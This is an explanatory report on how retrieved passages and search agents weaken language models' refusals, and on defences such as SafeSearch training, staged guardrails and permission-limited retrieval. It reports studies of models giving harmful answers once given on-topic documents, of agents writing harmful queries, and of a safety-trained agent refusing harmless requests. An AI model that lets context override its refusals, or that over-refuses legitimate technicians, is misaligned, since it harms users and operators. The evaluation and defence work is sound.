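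Giving a judge more context does not necessarily make it more accurate. She and colleagues asked five automated judges to assess answers to harmful questions, first with the question alone and then with five Wikipedia passages added. The answers stayed the same, but on average 8.4% of the verdicts changed. People checked 150 of these changes and found that 64% went from right to wrong. When the judges assessed the questions themselves, 10.9% of verdicts changed, 72% of them for the worse. One passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Researchers who show a judge the writer's whole context may therefore miss some of the harm they are trying to count.

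### Whether harmless passages raise harm

Both large tests found the most harm when the passages contained harmful material, but they differ on passages without it. An and colleagues found that models generally became less safe even though nearly all the retrieved paragraphs were safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, on-topic articles that lacked the answer clearly raised the rate of responses judged harmful in only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The rate rose slightly from a very low level in Phi-4-14B, and in the other three models it stayed near or fell below the rate without passages.

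The second test's much smaller size does not explain the difference, because an increase as large as Llama-3-8B's, from 0.3% to 7.9%, would have added about 26 unsafe answers to a set of 346.

A more likely reason is that the two tests used different definitions of a harmless passage. An and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the text looked unsafe, while the Ottawa researchers checked whether it answered the question. The classifier would probably have rated the interlock passage safe, even though it certainly contains the answer. If some of An and colleagues' safe paragraphs were like it, part of those paragraphs' effect should be counted with the effect of the answer-bearing articles in the later test.

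The tests differ in other ways too. An and colleagues let a retriever choose short paragraphs, whereas the Ottawa researchers supplied long extracts from articles they had picked. The tests used different questions, different judges and mostly different models, and even the two small Llama models come from different releases.

Nawal and colleagues tested three of the same models as the Ottawa researchers, which makes their study a useful third comparison. They used 320 harmful requests and sorted real web pages by how fully each supplied the requested content. GPT-4o scored the models' responses from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). When the team pasted the pages straight into the prompt, as an ordinary RAG system does, the average score across eight open models rose from 1.80 to 2.47, and every model's score increased. Those averages combine all kinds of page. The breakdown by kind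 comes from a second setting, in which the model fetched the page with a tool and scores were somewhat higher overall.

| Model | No page | Page opposes the act | Page discusses it without supplying what was asked | Page supplies what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.42 | 2.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 | 3.62 |

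Only Qwen's score clearly increases with pages that oppose the act, which matches the Ottawa result. All three scores rise with pages that merely discuss it, though Llama's are the least trustworthy because nearly half its outputs in this setting were tool commands instead of answers. The on-topic Wikipedia articles seem closer to the pages that merely discuss the act, so the two studies' results for Gemma and Llama still do not quite match.

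The instructions may explain this. The Ottawa researchers told the models to answer only from the documents, which makes it easier for a model to stop when it finds no answer there. Nawal and colleagues asked for a response "based on the content", which leaves more room to add things. Neither team varied the instruction on its own, so this is a guess, but a company could easily test it on its own assistant.

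The studies do agree about unrelated text. In the Ottawa test, it led to the safest responses from every model, and in Nawal and colleagues' test, it lowered the average score to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. This counts against the theory that any long context weakens a model's safety training. The Ottawa evidence on length is weaker than it appears, though, because the unrelated articles could be much shorter than the on-topic ones. In the example the researchers print, the unrelated articles total about 8,300 characters and the on-topic articles 33,900.

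Nawal and colleagues controlled for page length in a separate experiment on two Qwen models. They measured the probability that a response would begin with a word typical of a refusal. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.83 with no page, 0.18 with a relevant page that opposed the act, and 0.77 with an unrelated page of the same length. The experiment used requests where the effect had already appeared, so drops this steep are not typical. But the comparison suggests that a page's subject matters far more than its length.

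### Procedures from the writer's own knowledge

The on-topic articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench* did not contain the answers, yet Ministral gave an accurate harmful answer 18.8% of the time, Qwen 17.3% and Phi 12.7%. Unless the check on the articles missed something, the models must have drawn on their training, even though they were instructed to use only the documents.

In one example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it was given no passages. When given articles on the topic, it correctly said that they did not contain the details, but then listed considerations for carrying out the task anyway. When given unrelated articles, it also said that they did not contain the details, and added nothing further.

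Nawal and colleagues traced the source of such answers more closely. They gave two Qwen models 100 requests each, together with pages opposing the act, and examined the cases where the page had made the response more harmful, 26 for one model and 28 for the other. On the five-point scale, the pages averaged about 2 and the responses more than 4. About nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the responses did not appear on the page. The researchers also had the models answer the requests with their refusals disabled and no page in the context. In most of the cases they could compare, the original response shared more words with that answer than with the page.

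The researchers then replaced the terms specific to the harmful subject in the pages but kept the warnings. This restored most of the lost tendency to refuse, so the loss apparently came from the terms that made the pages relevant, not from the warnings.

Removing the interlock passage from the context may therefore not be enough to stop the writer from producing a bypass procedure. If the remaining passages discuss the same guard, the writer could still assemble one from general knowledge of interlocks. The likelihood should depend on how much the writer knows. For the larger of the two Qwen models, responses with a warning page averaged 4.15 on requests the model could answer harmfully with its refusals disabled, and 2.25 on the rest. A procedure for one manufacturer's machine, which the model has probably never seen, should be much harder to reproduce without the passage than a method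 found in any textbook. But an answer improvised from general knowledge could also be wrong for that machine, which would endanger the operator in a different way.

### Larger and newer models

The models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Those in *RAG-Safety-Bench* have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Ottawa researchers had limited computing power and left out commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and could have led to a ban. They invite people with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

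Larger models may be slightly less affected by the pages they are given. Nawal and colleagues tested four Qwen models and found that pages raised the average score by 0.72 points for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, and by 1.28 to 1.48 points for the three smaller ones.

They also tested six commercial or very large models, but only with pages that opposed the act. The increase was 0.07 points for both o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three refused nearly everything with or without a page, which is encouraging, but developers have since replaced all six with newer models. A page of warnings is also an easier test than a genuine document that answers the harmful question, and there seem to be no public results for current frontier models given both the question and such a document.

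Results from ordinary chat are a poor substitute for tests with retrieved passages. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests but 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that act through tools. Neither figure covers questions answered from retrieved passages, and the gap between them is a good reason not to assume that the chat figure applies there.

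A company can close part of this gap by testing its own assistant with its own documents. UNICC, a United Nations computing centre, and EPFL, a Swiss university, took this approach in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026). They evaluated a complete system that answers from World Bank documents, because the published tests of its language model, Apertus, had covered only the model itself.

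## When the model runs its own searches

In the systems described so far, a program searches once, using the user's question as the query, and passes the results to the model that writes the answer. A search agent is a language model that chooses when to search and what query to use. The same model then reads the results and writes the answer.

### The search loop

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, describe the agent's context at step t as

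C_t = (I, x, r_<t, q_<t, D_<t)

where I is the agent's instructions and x is the user's request. The other terms are everything from earlier steps: the model's reasoning r, its queries q and the passages D that those queries returned. At each step the model either writes more reasoning and a new query, or writes the final answer and stops. After a query, the retriever's results join the context for the next step.

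Each search adds passages to the context, and none are removed. Zhan and colleagues allowed three searches of three passages each, so the model could have nine passages in its context when it answered, even though the user wrote none of the queries.

Suppose the factory operator types that a guard keeps stopping the line. The agent sensibly starts by searching for common causes of guard stops on that machine. One result, a passage on fault codes, names the interlock switch and refers the reader to the chapter on suspending it during authorised maintenance. The agent then includes the names of the switch and the procedure in its second query. The interlock passage is now the best match in the manual, even if it ranked too low to be retrieved with the operator's own words. BehnamGhader and colleagues showed how well a retriever can find a harmful passage when the query is specific. Here the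 model wrote the specific query, although the operator never asked for a bypass.

An agent can also produce a prohibited procedure that no single passage contains. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that agents writing long reports combine scattered findings into clear steps, which can make their answers to harmful requests more dangerous than those of ordinary chat. Several passages about the same guard might each be harmless but together explain how to bypass it.

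### Wider access and fewer refusals

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how access to outside sources affects refusals. They ran four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each without retrieval, with a Wikipedia search and with a search of the open web. The table shows the percentage of requests refused on two sets of harmful prompts, XSTest and SafeArena. All the agents in the table use the same software.

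| Model | XSTest, no retrieval | XSTest, Wikipedia | XSTest, web | SafeArena, no retrieval | SafeArena, Wikipedia | SafeArena, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 90% | 62% | 67% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 82% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemma3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 88% | 63% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 75% | 68% | 57% |

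Every model refused less often with retrieval. The same happened on two further sets of prompts that invite biased answers. Moving from Wikipedia to the web made much less difference, and the refusal rate rose in three of the ten comparisons in the table, so most of the drop came from giving the model a search tool at all. Adding safety instructions usually restored some of the refusals, but seldom all of them. GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia refused fewer XSTest prompts with the instructions (76%) than without them (85%).

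Yu and colleagues also tested LLaMA3.2-3B with an embedding-based retriever, which is closer to what a company would use. Refusals on XSTest fell from 97% to 68%, but the average safety score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59 out of 5, so many of the new answers were harmless. The decline was much more serious on SafeArena, where the refusal rate fell from 82% to 36% and the safety score from 4.65 to 3.54.

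Retrieval reduced refusal rates less in larger models. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, refused 82% of SafeArena requests without retrieval and 24% with retrieval from Wikipedia. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 91% and 70%.

The paper claims that the decline is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". The abstract of the version listed by the NeurIPS conference, *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, similarly attributes the decline to "the mere presence of retrieved content". The evidence comes from three Wikipedia agents built on LLaMA3.2-3B. One made a single query and read one document. Another searched in four rounds and retrieved ten documents each time. The third did the same with better queries, which nearly tripled the share of relevant documents it found on a separate fact-checking test. Most of the decline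 already appeared in the agent that read one document, and more documents or better queries changed little.

That comparison varied how much the agents retrieved and how accurately, but did not deliberately vary what the documents said. In the earlier results from An and colleagues, Nawal and colleagues and *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the content made a large difference. Harm rose most with harmful text and, on average, did not rise with unrelated text.

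The claim is therefore too broad, but a narrower claim holds, that one relevant document can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Even the finding about quantity may not apply to every model, since An and colleagues found that models tended to become more vulnerable as they received more documents.

Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and summarise may lead a model to treat a request as a task to complete instead of judging whether to complete it. All three of their Wikipedia agents had such instructions, which could be why they behaved so similarly.

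### Agents compared with a single search

Unlike ordinary RAG, an agent can choose not to search. Zhan and colleagues measured how much this helps by running each of four models alone, with one automatic search on the user's request, and as an agent. Every search used BM25 on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge labelled unsafe on two sets of plainly worded harmful requests, RRB (919 requests) and StrongREJECT (313).

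| Model | RRB, alone | RRB, one search | RRB, agent | StrongREJECT, alone | StrongREJECT, one search | StrongREJECT, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 29.8% | 50.9% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.2% | 44.3% | 29.1% | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 10.5% | 21.7% | 11.8% | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 5.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

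Without search, the Mistral model was the safest, giving unsafe answers to 1.9% of StrongREJECT requests, or about 6 of the 313. When it ran its own searches as an agent, the rate rose to 11.2%, or about 35 requests. A single automatic search raised the rate just as much, so the increase does not seem to come from letting the model run its own searches. The three Qwen models were safer as agents than with the automatic search, and the largest agent was about as safe as the same model without search.

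The agents gave the fewest unsafe answers when they did not search and the most when at least one of their queries was unsafe. This doesn't prove that the queries caused the harm, because a model willing to help with a harmful request is probably also more willing to run searches for it. The pattern was weak in a third set of requests, WildTeaming, which uses tricks such as role-play to get around safety training. More than half of the answers to those requests were unsafe even without a search.

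### Training an agent to search safely

Developers often improve search agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for finding correct answers. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen agent this way, the share of its StrongREJECT answers that were unsafe rose from 27.3% to 36.3%. It also searched more often on harmful requests, and more of its searches were unsafe.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) suggest that training for correct answers rewards queries that closely mirror the request, which works well for ordinary questions but is dangerous for harmful ones. Under normal conditions, their trained models refused about as reliably as before training. The trained Qwen model often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example about the legal consequences of a crime, but the trained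 Llama model wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web. When the researchers made the models search before they could refuse, the queries scored up to about 69% lower on safety than before training. Adding a training penalty for internal activity associated with harmful queries restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy.

Zhan and colleagues instead have a judge assess the queries directly. Their method, SafeSearch, mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests during training. For a harmful request, leaving out a formatting penalty and an overall scale factor, the reward is

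R = F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)

F is −1.5 if the final answer is unsafe and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4, so an answer that explains the risks or offers a safe alternative scores higher than a bare refusal. Each v is +1 for a safe query, −3.5 for an unsafe one, and 0 if the agent did not make that search. An agent that makes one unsafe query followed by one safe query gets 0.01 × (−3.5 + 0.9) = −0.026 for those two queries.

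The query reward is tiny compared with the possible range of F, but the training applies it at the end of each query, so the model gets feedback on the step that went wrong. The trained 7B agent gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of RRB requests with the query reward and 8.9% without it.

### Blocking searches and filtering documents

The researchers also tried two simpler measures on the agent trained only for accuracy. One skipped any search with an unsafe query, and the other removed unsafe documents from the results. The table compares them with SafeSearch on the 7B model. Helpfulness is the average score, from 1 to 4, of the answers judged safe.

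| Agent | Unsafe, RRB | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Unsafe, WildTeaming | Helpfulness, RRB | Helpfulness, StrongREJECT | Helpfulness, WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.55 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| With unsafe searches blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.66 |
| With unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% | 2.53 | 2.27 | 2.82 |
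| SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.69 | 2.65 | 2.16 |

Blocking searches helped slightly more than removing documents, but neither helped much. SafeSearch reduced unsafe answers by more than 90% on all three sets. On ordinary questions, all four versions were about equally accurate.

The 90% figure is probably too generous, because the model that judged the test answers had also supplied the rewards in training. Zhan and colleagues repeated the assessment with Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human reviewers more often, and found a reduction of between 79% and 85%. Reductions were also smaller for the 3B model, at 72% on RRB, 76% on StrongREJECT and 45% on WildTeaming.

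Much of the improvement seems to come from searching less. The agent trained only for accuracy searched on 68.6% of StrongREJECT requests, while the SafeSearch agent searched on 4.9%. The SafeSearch agent also refused more of the harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, 12.1% instead of 1.0%. In the factory, a technician with a legitimate question about the interlock might be refused.

The failure of the document filter is good evidence against relying on a general filter for harmful text, but much weaker evidence against removing a known passage before the writer receives it. The test used Wikipedia, and the model could answer many of the requests from its training. The untrained 7B model gave unsafe answers to 16.2% of RRB requests with no documents at all, and no document filter can prevent that. The interlock passage, by contrast, describes a particular machine that the model may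 know little about, and the factory can label the passage in advance.

### Separating the fetch from the request

Nawal and colleagues looked more closely at what happens after an agent has chosen a page. Their framework, AgentReveal, matches 320 harmful requests to 1,405 web pages. They supplied the page's address, so the main experiments don't test how an agent writes queries or picks sources.

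In one version, the model received the address and the harmful request together, fetched the page and answered. In the other, it fetched the page after a neutral request and received the harmful request in the next turn. On the team's five-point scale, the eight open models averaged 2.66 when they fetched and answered in the same turn and 2.44 when they did so in separate turns, compared with 1.80 without a page.

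The researchers call the difference a commitment bias, meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it by fetching a page. The extra turn alone might explain part of the benefit, so they tested that separately on six models. Adding a harmless exchange at the start, while keeping the fetch and the request together, achieved only about a third of the reduction.

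Separation had a small effect, removing 0.22 of the 0.86 points that the pages had added, or about a quarter. Among six commercial or very large models, again tested only with pages opposing the act, separation lowered the score for five but raised it by 0.37 points for DeepSeek-V3. Separation at least improved performance on ordinary trivia questions, raising the average accuracy of seven models from 68.5% to 85.0%.

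In both versions, the same model has the page in its context when it writes the answer, and nothing has established whether the user is allowed to see what the page contains. If the factory's agent loads the maintenance chapter in one turn and reads the operator's complaint in the next, the interlock passage is still in its context. Separating permissions, rather than just the timing of the steps, would require a different design, such as removing search credentials from the model that writes the answer so that another program controls what it receives.

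Choosing pages that warn against the act is not enough either. Such pages raised the average score across the eight models from 1.80 to 2.25 when fetching and answering were combined. Nawal and colleagues describe this as a 25% increase in harmful compliance, although percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. The increase was statistically clear for five of the eight models.

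The team also checked whether agents would fetch pages for harmful requests without being given an address. With an optional web tool and an instruction to consult the web, Qwen2.5-3B tried to fetch a page for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. The test recorded only the decision to fetch, so it doesn't show what the models would have answered.

### Filters, summaries and splitting

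Nawal and colleagues then tested several measures that a company might add to such a system. When Llama Guard 3 checked pages before the model received them, it left about three-quarters unflagged, including many that were not harmful in themselves.

Replacing each page with a 400-word factual summary helped somewhat. In a test on six models, the average increase over having no page fell from 0.92 to 0.58 points. A good summary keeps the page's subject, which seems to be what weakens the refusals.

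Splitting pages into passages helped even less. The researchers cut each page into 512-token passages and used BM25 to select the five that best matched the harmful request. The average score fell only from 2.66 to 2.62, and the share of responses scoring 3 or more rose for two of the six models. Selecting passages this way is the ordinary RAG procedure, and it tends to discard the parts of a page least related to the harmful request.

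Checking the finished answers was much more effective. Across all eight models, the share of responses scoring 3 or more fell from 46.4% to 5.1%, compared with 3.6% when the same filter checked answers written without a page. But the false-positive rate was 21% to 25%, against 7% to 9% without a page, so a technician could lose many legitimate answers.

Finally, the researchers gave Llama Guard the request and the page together. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. When it received the harmful requests without the pages, it flagged 97.1% of them. When the researchers kept the pages but replaced each harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page, it flagged 35.0% of the pairs. The classifier was relying mostly on the wording of the request, so it has little to detect when an operator complains about a machine guard or asks for a summary of the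 maintenance chapter.

When an agent runs its own searches, developers can check its intermediate steps as well as the user's request and the final answer. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a system with separate checks on the user's input, the agent's plan, its research and its output. Each check assigns the content a category and a severity from 1 to 3. The system refuses and ends the run at the highest severity, redacts or repairs content at lower ones, and sends uncertain cases to a person. In the factory, a check during the research stage could catch the agent's second query, which names the interlock. The check would also need information about the user, because a request from a technician with a permit could lead the agent to run the same query.

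## Limiting the search to what the person may read

A similarity score doesn't account for who is asking, but companies usually have that information already. The factory has a directory of employees, their jobs and their groups, and its file server uses the directory to decide who can open which folder. A retrieval permission applies the same decision to the assistant's search, so the retriever ranks only passages that the person can already open.

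### From a sign-in to a permitted set

The process has four steps:

1. The operator signs in, and the login service issues a signed token that identifies the account.
2. A program looks up the account's groups and attributes, such as "operator, line 3".
3. From these it derives the permitted set, which contains every passage the account may read.
4. The retriever scores the question against the passages in that set and returns the best k.

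The language model should have no part in the first three steps. If the operator types "I am a maintenance technician", that sentence becomes part of the question and may raise the interlock passage's score, but it should not change the account's groups. A search agent can write its own queries but should not be able to choose the identity attached to them.

Kumar implements this in PostgreSQL. Each row of a database table holds one passage, its embedding, the customer it belongs to and the roles that may read it. A feature called row-level security attaches a condition to the table, and the database applies that condition to every query. Trusted software sets the customer and roles at the start of each request. If it fails to do so, the condition matches no rows, so the search returns nothing instead of exposing every passage.

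The condition does not apply to the table's owner unless an administrator forces it to, and it never applies to a superuser, so an assistant should not connect as either. Any database session can also change the settings that hold the customer and roles, so an agent that writes its own database commands could switch to another customer's identity. To prevent this, Kumar proposes letting the agent call only a fixed search function, or having the database check the identity against a signed token.

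### Access lists, roles and attributes

The simplest form of permission is an access control list, which names the users who may read each document. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), a study of permissions in databases of embeddings, notes that such lists are hard to maintain when there are many users and the permissions keep changing. When the factory hires a technician, an administrator has to add the technician's name to the list for every manual they need.

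Role-based access control avoids this by giving documents to roles and roles to people. A person's permitted set is the union of what their roles open:

auth(u) = ⋃ docs(r), over every role r that user u holds

If the operator role gives access to documents 1, 2 and 3 and the first-aider role gives access to 3 and 8, an operator who is also a first-aider can read 1, 2, 3 and 8. Zhong and colleagues say that companies typically have tens to hundreds of roles but tens of thousands of users, so permissions take far less work to maintain by role than by user. In this basic model, an extra role can only add to what a person may read, so the factory could not use a "trainee" role to block the maintenance manual for somebody whose other role allows it.

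Attribute-based access control decides whether a person may read a document when they request it, using facts about the person, the document and the circumstances. For example, a rule could open the maintenance chapter for machine 7 to a technician with up-to-date training and a work permit for that machine today. Roles suit OSHA's distinction between affected and authorized employees, because that distinction depends mostly on a person's duties. They represent permits poorly, because the factory would need a separate role for every machine and would have to keep reassigning it. The weakness of attributes is that they depend on good records, so a technician can still read the chapter if nobody closes the permit when the job ends.

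### Rights that pass from documents to passages

Permissions usually apply to documents, whereas the retriever works with passages. Zhong and colleagues set permissions for each document, so all the embeddings made from its paragraphs share them. An indexing program can carry these permissions over by copying the document's identifier or its list of permitted roles into the metadata of each passage.

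This is convenient but coarse. If the factory's manual is a single file that operators may open, their permitted set also includes its interlock passage. To exclude the passage, the factory would have to move the maintenance chapter into a separate document or give the passage its own access rights.

Text that a system derives from documents also needs access rights. Suppose an indexing program writes one summary of a manual that operators may read and an accident report that only safety staff may read. The summary should be open only to people who may read both documents. Giving it the manual's access rights would disclose part of the report to operators.

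The embeddings need protection as well. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a list of AI security risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, warns that attackers can invert embeddings and recover a significant amount of the source text. If a company restricts a passage but leaves its embedding readable, an attacker may therefore still be able to recover much of the passage.

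### Filtering before, during or after the search

A system can apply the permitted set before, during or after the similarity search. If it filters before the search, it scores only the permitted passages. When the comparison is exact, the person gets the k best passages they may read, provided there are at least k. The search makes one comparison for each permitted passage. For somebody who may read 36,000 passages out of a million, that is a manageable 36,000 comparisons, but for somebody who may read nearly all of them, it is almost a million.

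Filtering during the search means checking permissions while exploring an index and collecting only permitted passages. Filtering afterwards means ranking the whole collection, taking the best candidates and discarding those the person may not read. This second method is the easiest to add to an existing system, but it can leave the model with very few passages to write from.

If the search fetches K candidates, and each is permitted with probability p independently of the others, then

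average number of survivors = K × p

probability that none survives = (1 − p)^K

With ten candidates and one in ten permitted, one passage survives on average. The probability that none survives is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The obvious remedy is to fetch more candidates:

| Candidates fetched | Survivors on average | Chance of no survivors | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% | almost 100% |
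| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% | 45% |
| 200 | 20 | almost 0% | under 1% |

Fetching 100 candidates gives ten survivors on average, yet it still falls short of ten almost half the time.

Candidates are seldom independent in practice, partly because passages inherit their documents' access rights and a question often matches several passages from the same document. In the extreme case, all ten candidates come from one document, and the filter keeps all ten for one query in ten and none for the rest. The average is still one passage per query, but the chance of getting none rises from 35% to 90%.

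How many candidates a person loses also depends on their job. Payroll staff mostly ask about payroll, and they are allowed to read most of what those questions match. The operator's question about a guard matches the maintenance chapter best, so an operator without access to that chapter would lose more candidates than the average suggests. The writer may then use its training to supply the missing information, as the tests with on-topic articles showed.

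A short list of results can also reveal that passages the operator may not read matched the question. The operator can infer this if they may read thousands of passages but get two results instead of the usual ten. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition of the list warns that where several customers share a system, an attacker can sometimes learn about another customer's documents despite login checks. An attacker could do this by counting missing results.

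Filtering search results outside the database endangers confidentiality because it sends forbidden text to another program and relies on that program to remove it. Eric (2026) warns against searching a whole shared index and leaving the application to delete other customers' results in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* ("Security issues of vector databases and embeddings"), part of a Taiwanese blog series on AI security. Kumar also considers this fragile, because a single new agent or debugging script that skips the deletion could cause a leak. Row-level security can also filter late, after the index has produced its candidates, but the forbidden passages never leave the database, so the main drawback is less complete results.

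### Why approximate indexes lose permitted passages

In a large collection, comparing the question with every passage is slow, so most systems use an approximate index. One of the most widely used is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each embedding to several similar ones. A search starts at a fixed entry point, moves repeatedly to neighbours that are closer to the question, and keeps a shortlist of the best passages found so far. With a longer shortlist, the search finds more of the true best matches but takes more time.

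Strict permissions can empty the shortlist. If it holds 40 passages and the person may read one in ten, four remain on average. If the person may read only one in a hundred, none remain in about 67% of queries, again assuming independence. The index contains permitted passages, but the search stopped before it reached them. No error appears, and Kumar observes that the agent just gives thinner answers, and teams often blame the language model or the embeddings.

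Checking permissions during the search creates a different problem, because the links that lead to a permitted passage may all run through forbidden ones. If the search doesn't follow those links, it never reaches the permitted passage. If it follows them but leaves the forbidden passages out of the results, it can spend most of its time on text it cannot return.

### Indexes built for filtered searches

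The simplest remedy is to keep searching the index until enough passages pass the filter. Version 0.8.0 of pgvector, the PostgreSQL extension that Kumar uses, can do this up to a limit, which is 20,000 rows by default. This solves most ordinary cases. However, if only one passage in 10,000 is permitted, a search of 20,000 rows will find about two on average.

*ACORN* (2024) changes the index. It builds on HNSW but keeps the links dense enough for a search to move through the items that meet the filter, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which filters people will use. At a recall of 0.9, where searches find 90% of the true best matches, it handled 2 to 10 times as many queries per second as earlier methods on established benchmarks, more than 30 times as many on newer ones with more complex filters, and more than 1,000 times as many on a collection of 25 million embeddings. The full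 version handled up to five times as many queries per second as a lighter version, but its index took 9 to 53 times as long to build.

Another approach is to build a separate index for each role. A search in a role's own index needs no filtering, but a document that several roles may read needs a copy in each index. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the separate indexes took up to seven times the memory of one shared index. Building an index for every combination of roles could take more than 50 times as much memory again, for searches that were less than twice as fast.

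Their system, HoneyBee, is a compromise. It groups roles into overlapping indexes and copies documents where doing so saves the most search time, up to a memory limit set by the administrator. A small table records which indexes to search for each user or combination of roles. The grouping is only for speed, and HoneyBee still applies the permission filter to the results. Compared with row-level security on a single index, it made searches up to 13.5 times faster while using 1.24 times the memory.

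The benefit depends heavily on how a company arranges its roles. In separate tests, Zhong and colleagues used a million rows of Wikipedia text with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles, and held recall at 0.95. When the roles formed a tree, as in a company with departments and offices, the average user could read 3.6% of the documents, and HoneyBee was six times as fast as row-level security while using 1.4 times the storage. With randomly assigned roles, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage. When users held up to nine roles and could read 28.5% of the documents on average, even a separate index for every role was hardly faster than filtering afterwards, because enough candidates survived the filter.

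HoneyBee and *ACORN* can also be combined. In the tree-shaped test, the combination was about three times as fast as a single *ACORN* index and used 1.2 times the storage. A factory with a few tens of thousands of passages probably needs neither, since it can compare each question with every permitted passage.

### When the assistant has more access than the person

A correct permitted set limits the search only if the assistant searches with the permissions of the person asking. Many programs connect to a database through a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a person. If the assistant uses a service account that can read every document, it can fetch an accident report for an operator who has no right to open it.

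The computer scientist Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the file that held the billing records in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. The compiler had its own authority as well as the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

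An assistant with a powerful service account is in the same position. The operator supplies the request, the assistant supplies the access, and the database sees only the assistant's account. The remedy is to send the user's verified identity with every search and allow only what both parties may read:

permitted set = auth(user) ∩ auth(assistant)

Restricting what the assistant can search is useful too. A manager may have access to salary records, but an assistant for machine manuals does not need to search them on the manager's behalf.

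Some answers have more than one reader. If a supervisor asks the assistant a question in a group chat, the operators in the chat also see the answer. The search should then include only documents that everyone in the chat may read, or the assistant should reply to the supervisor privately.

### Routes around the search filter

A search filter covers only the searches that go through it. An assistant can obtain text in several other ways, and each needs the same permission check.

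To save time and money, a system may store finished answers and reuse them when a new question is similar enough to an old one. This can bypass the permission filter. Suppose a technician with a permit asks how to service the guard and gets a detailed answer. When the operator later asks nearly the same question, the system returns the technician's answer without running a search, so the filter never runs either. The system can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each group of people with identical rights, or by checking the operator's rights to every document behind the stored answer. It also has to discard stored answers when those rights change.

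Many assistants can open a document by its number as well as search for it. An operator might be allowed to read a passage on fault codes that refers to "document 4417", and a search agent might reasonably try to open that document. If the developer put the permission check only in the search function, the agent gets the whole document, even if the operator isn't allowed to read it. Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. Row-level security largely avoids it, because the condition is attached to the table and applies to lookups by number as well as similarity searches.

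Graph links cause a similar problem. Some RAG systems store connections between passages, machines and people, then add the neighbours of the best matches to the results. If a system checks permissions only for the initial matches, it can follow a link from a permitted passage about a machine guard to a restricted accident report. It needs to check permissions for every passage it reaches. The links may also need their own access rights, because a link between a named employee and an accident reveals information even to someone who cannot open the report.

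Stored permissions also become outdated. An index that copies them from a file server every night can be wrong for most of a day after somebody changes them. Zhong and colleagues note that roles tend to be stable while the people who hold them change often. Looking up a person's roles for each question therefore makes sense, even if the index stores which roles may read each passage. An operator who left the maintenance team this morning then loses that team's access immediately, but a document that an administrator restricted at noon remains searchable under its old permissions until the next nightly copy.

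Deleted documents can remain available for the same reason. Eric reports an earlier experiment in which a model kept reading a withdrawn document until somebody rebuilt the collection made from it. Similarly, if the operator loses access partway through a long conversation, passages from earlier searches stay in the writer's context unless the system removes them.

### Hidden from search but still open to read

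Companies sometimes hide a document from search when they ought to restrict access to it. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery feature keeps a site on SharePoint, Microsoft's document platform, out of organisation-wide search and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it does not change who may open the files. Administrators have been advised to use it on sites with untidy permissions and fix the permissions later.

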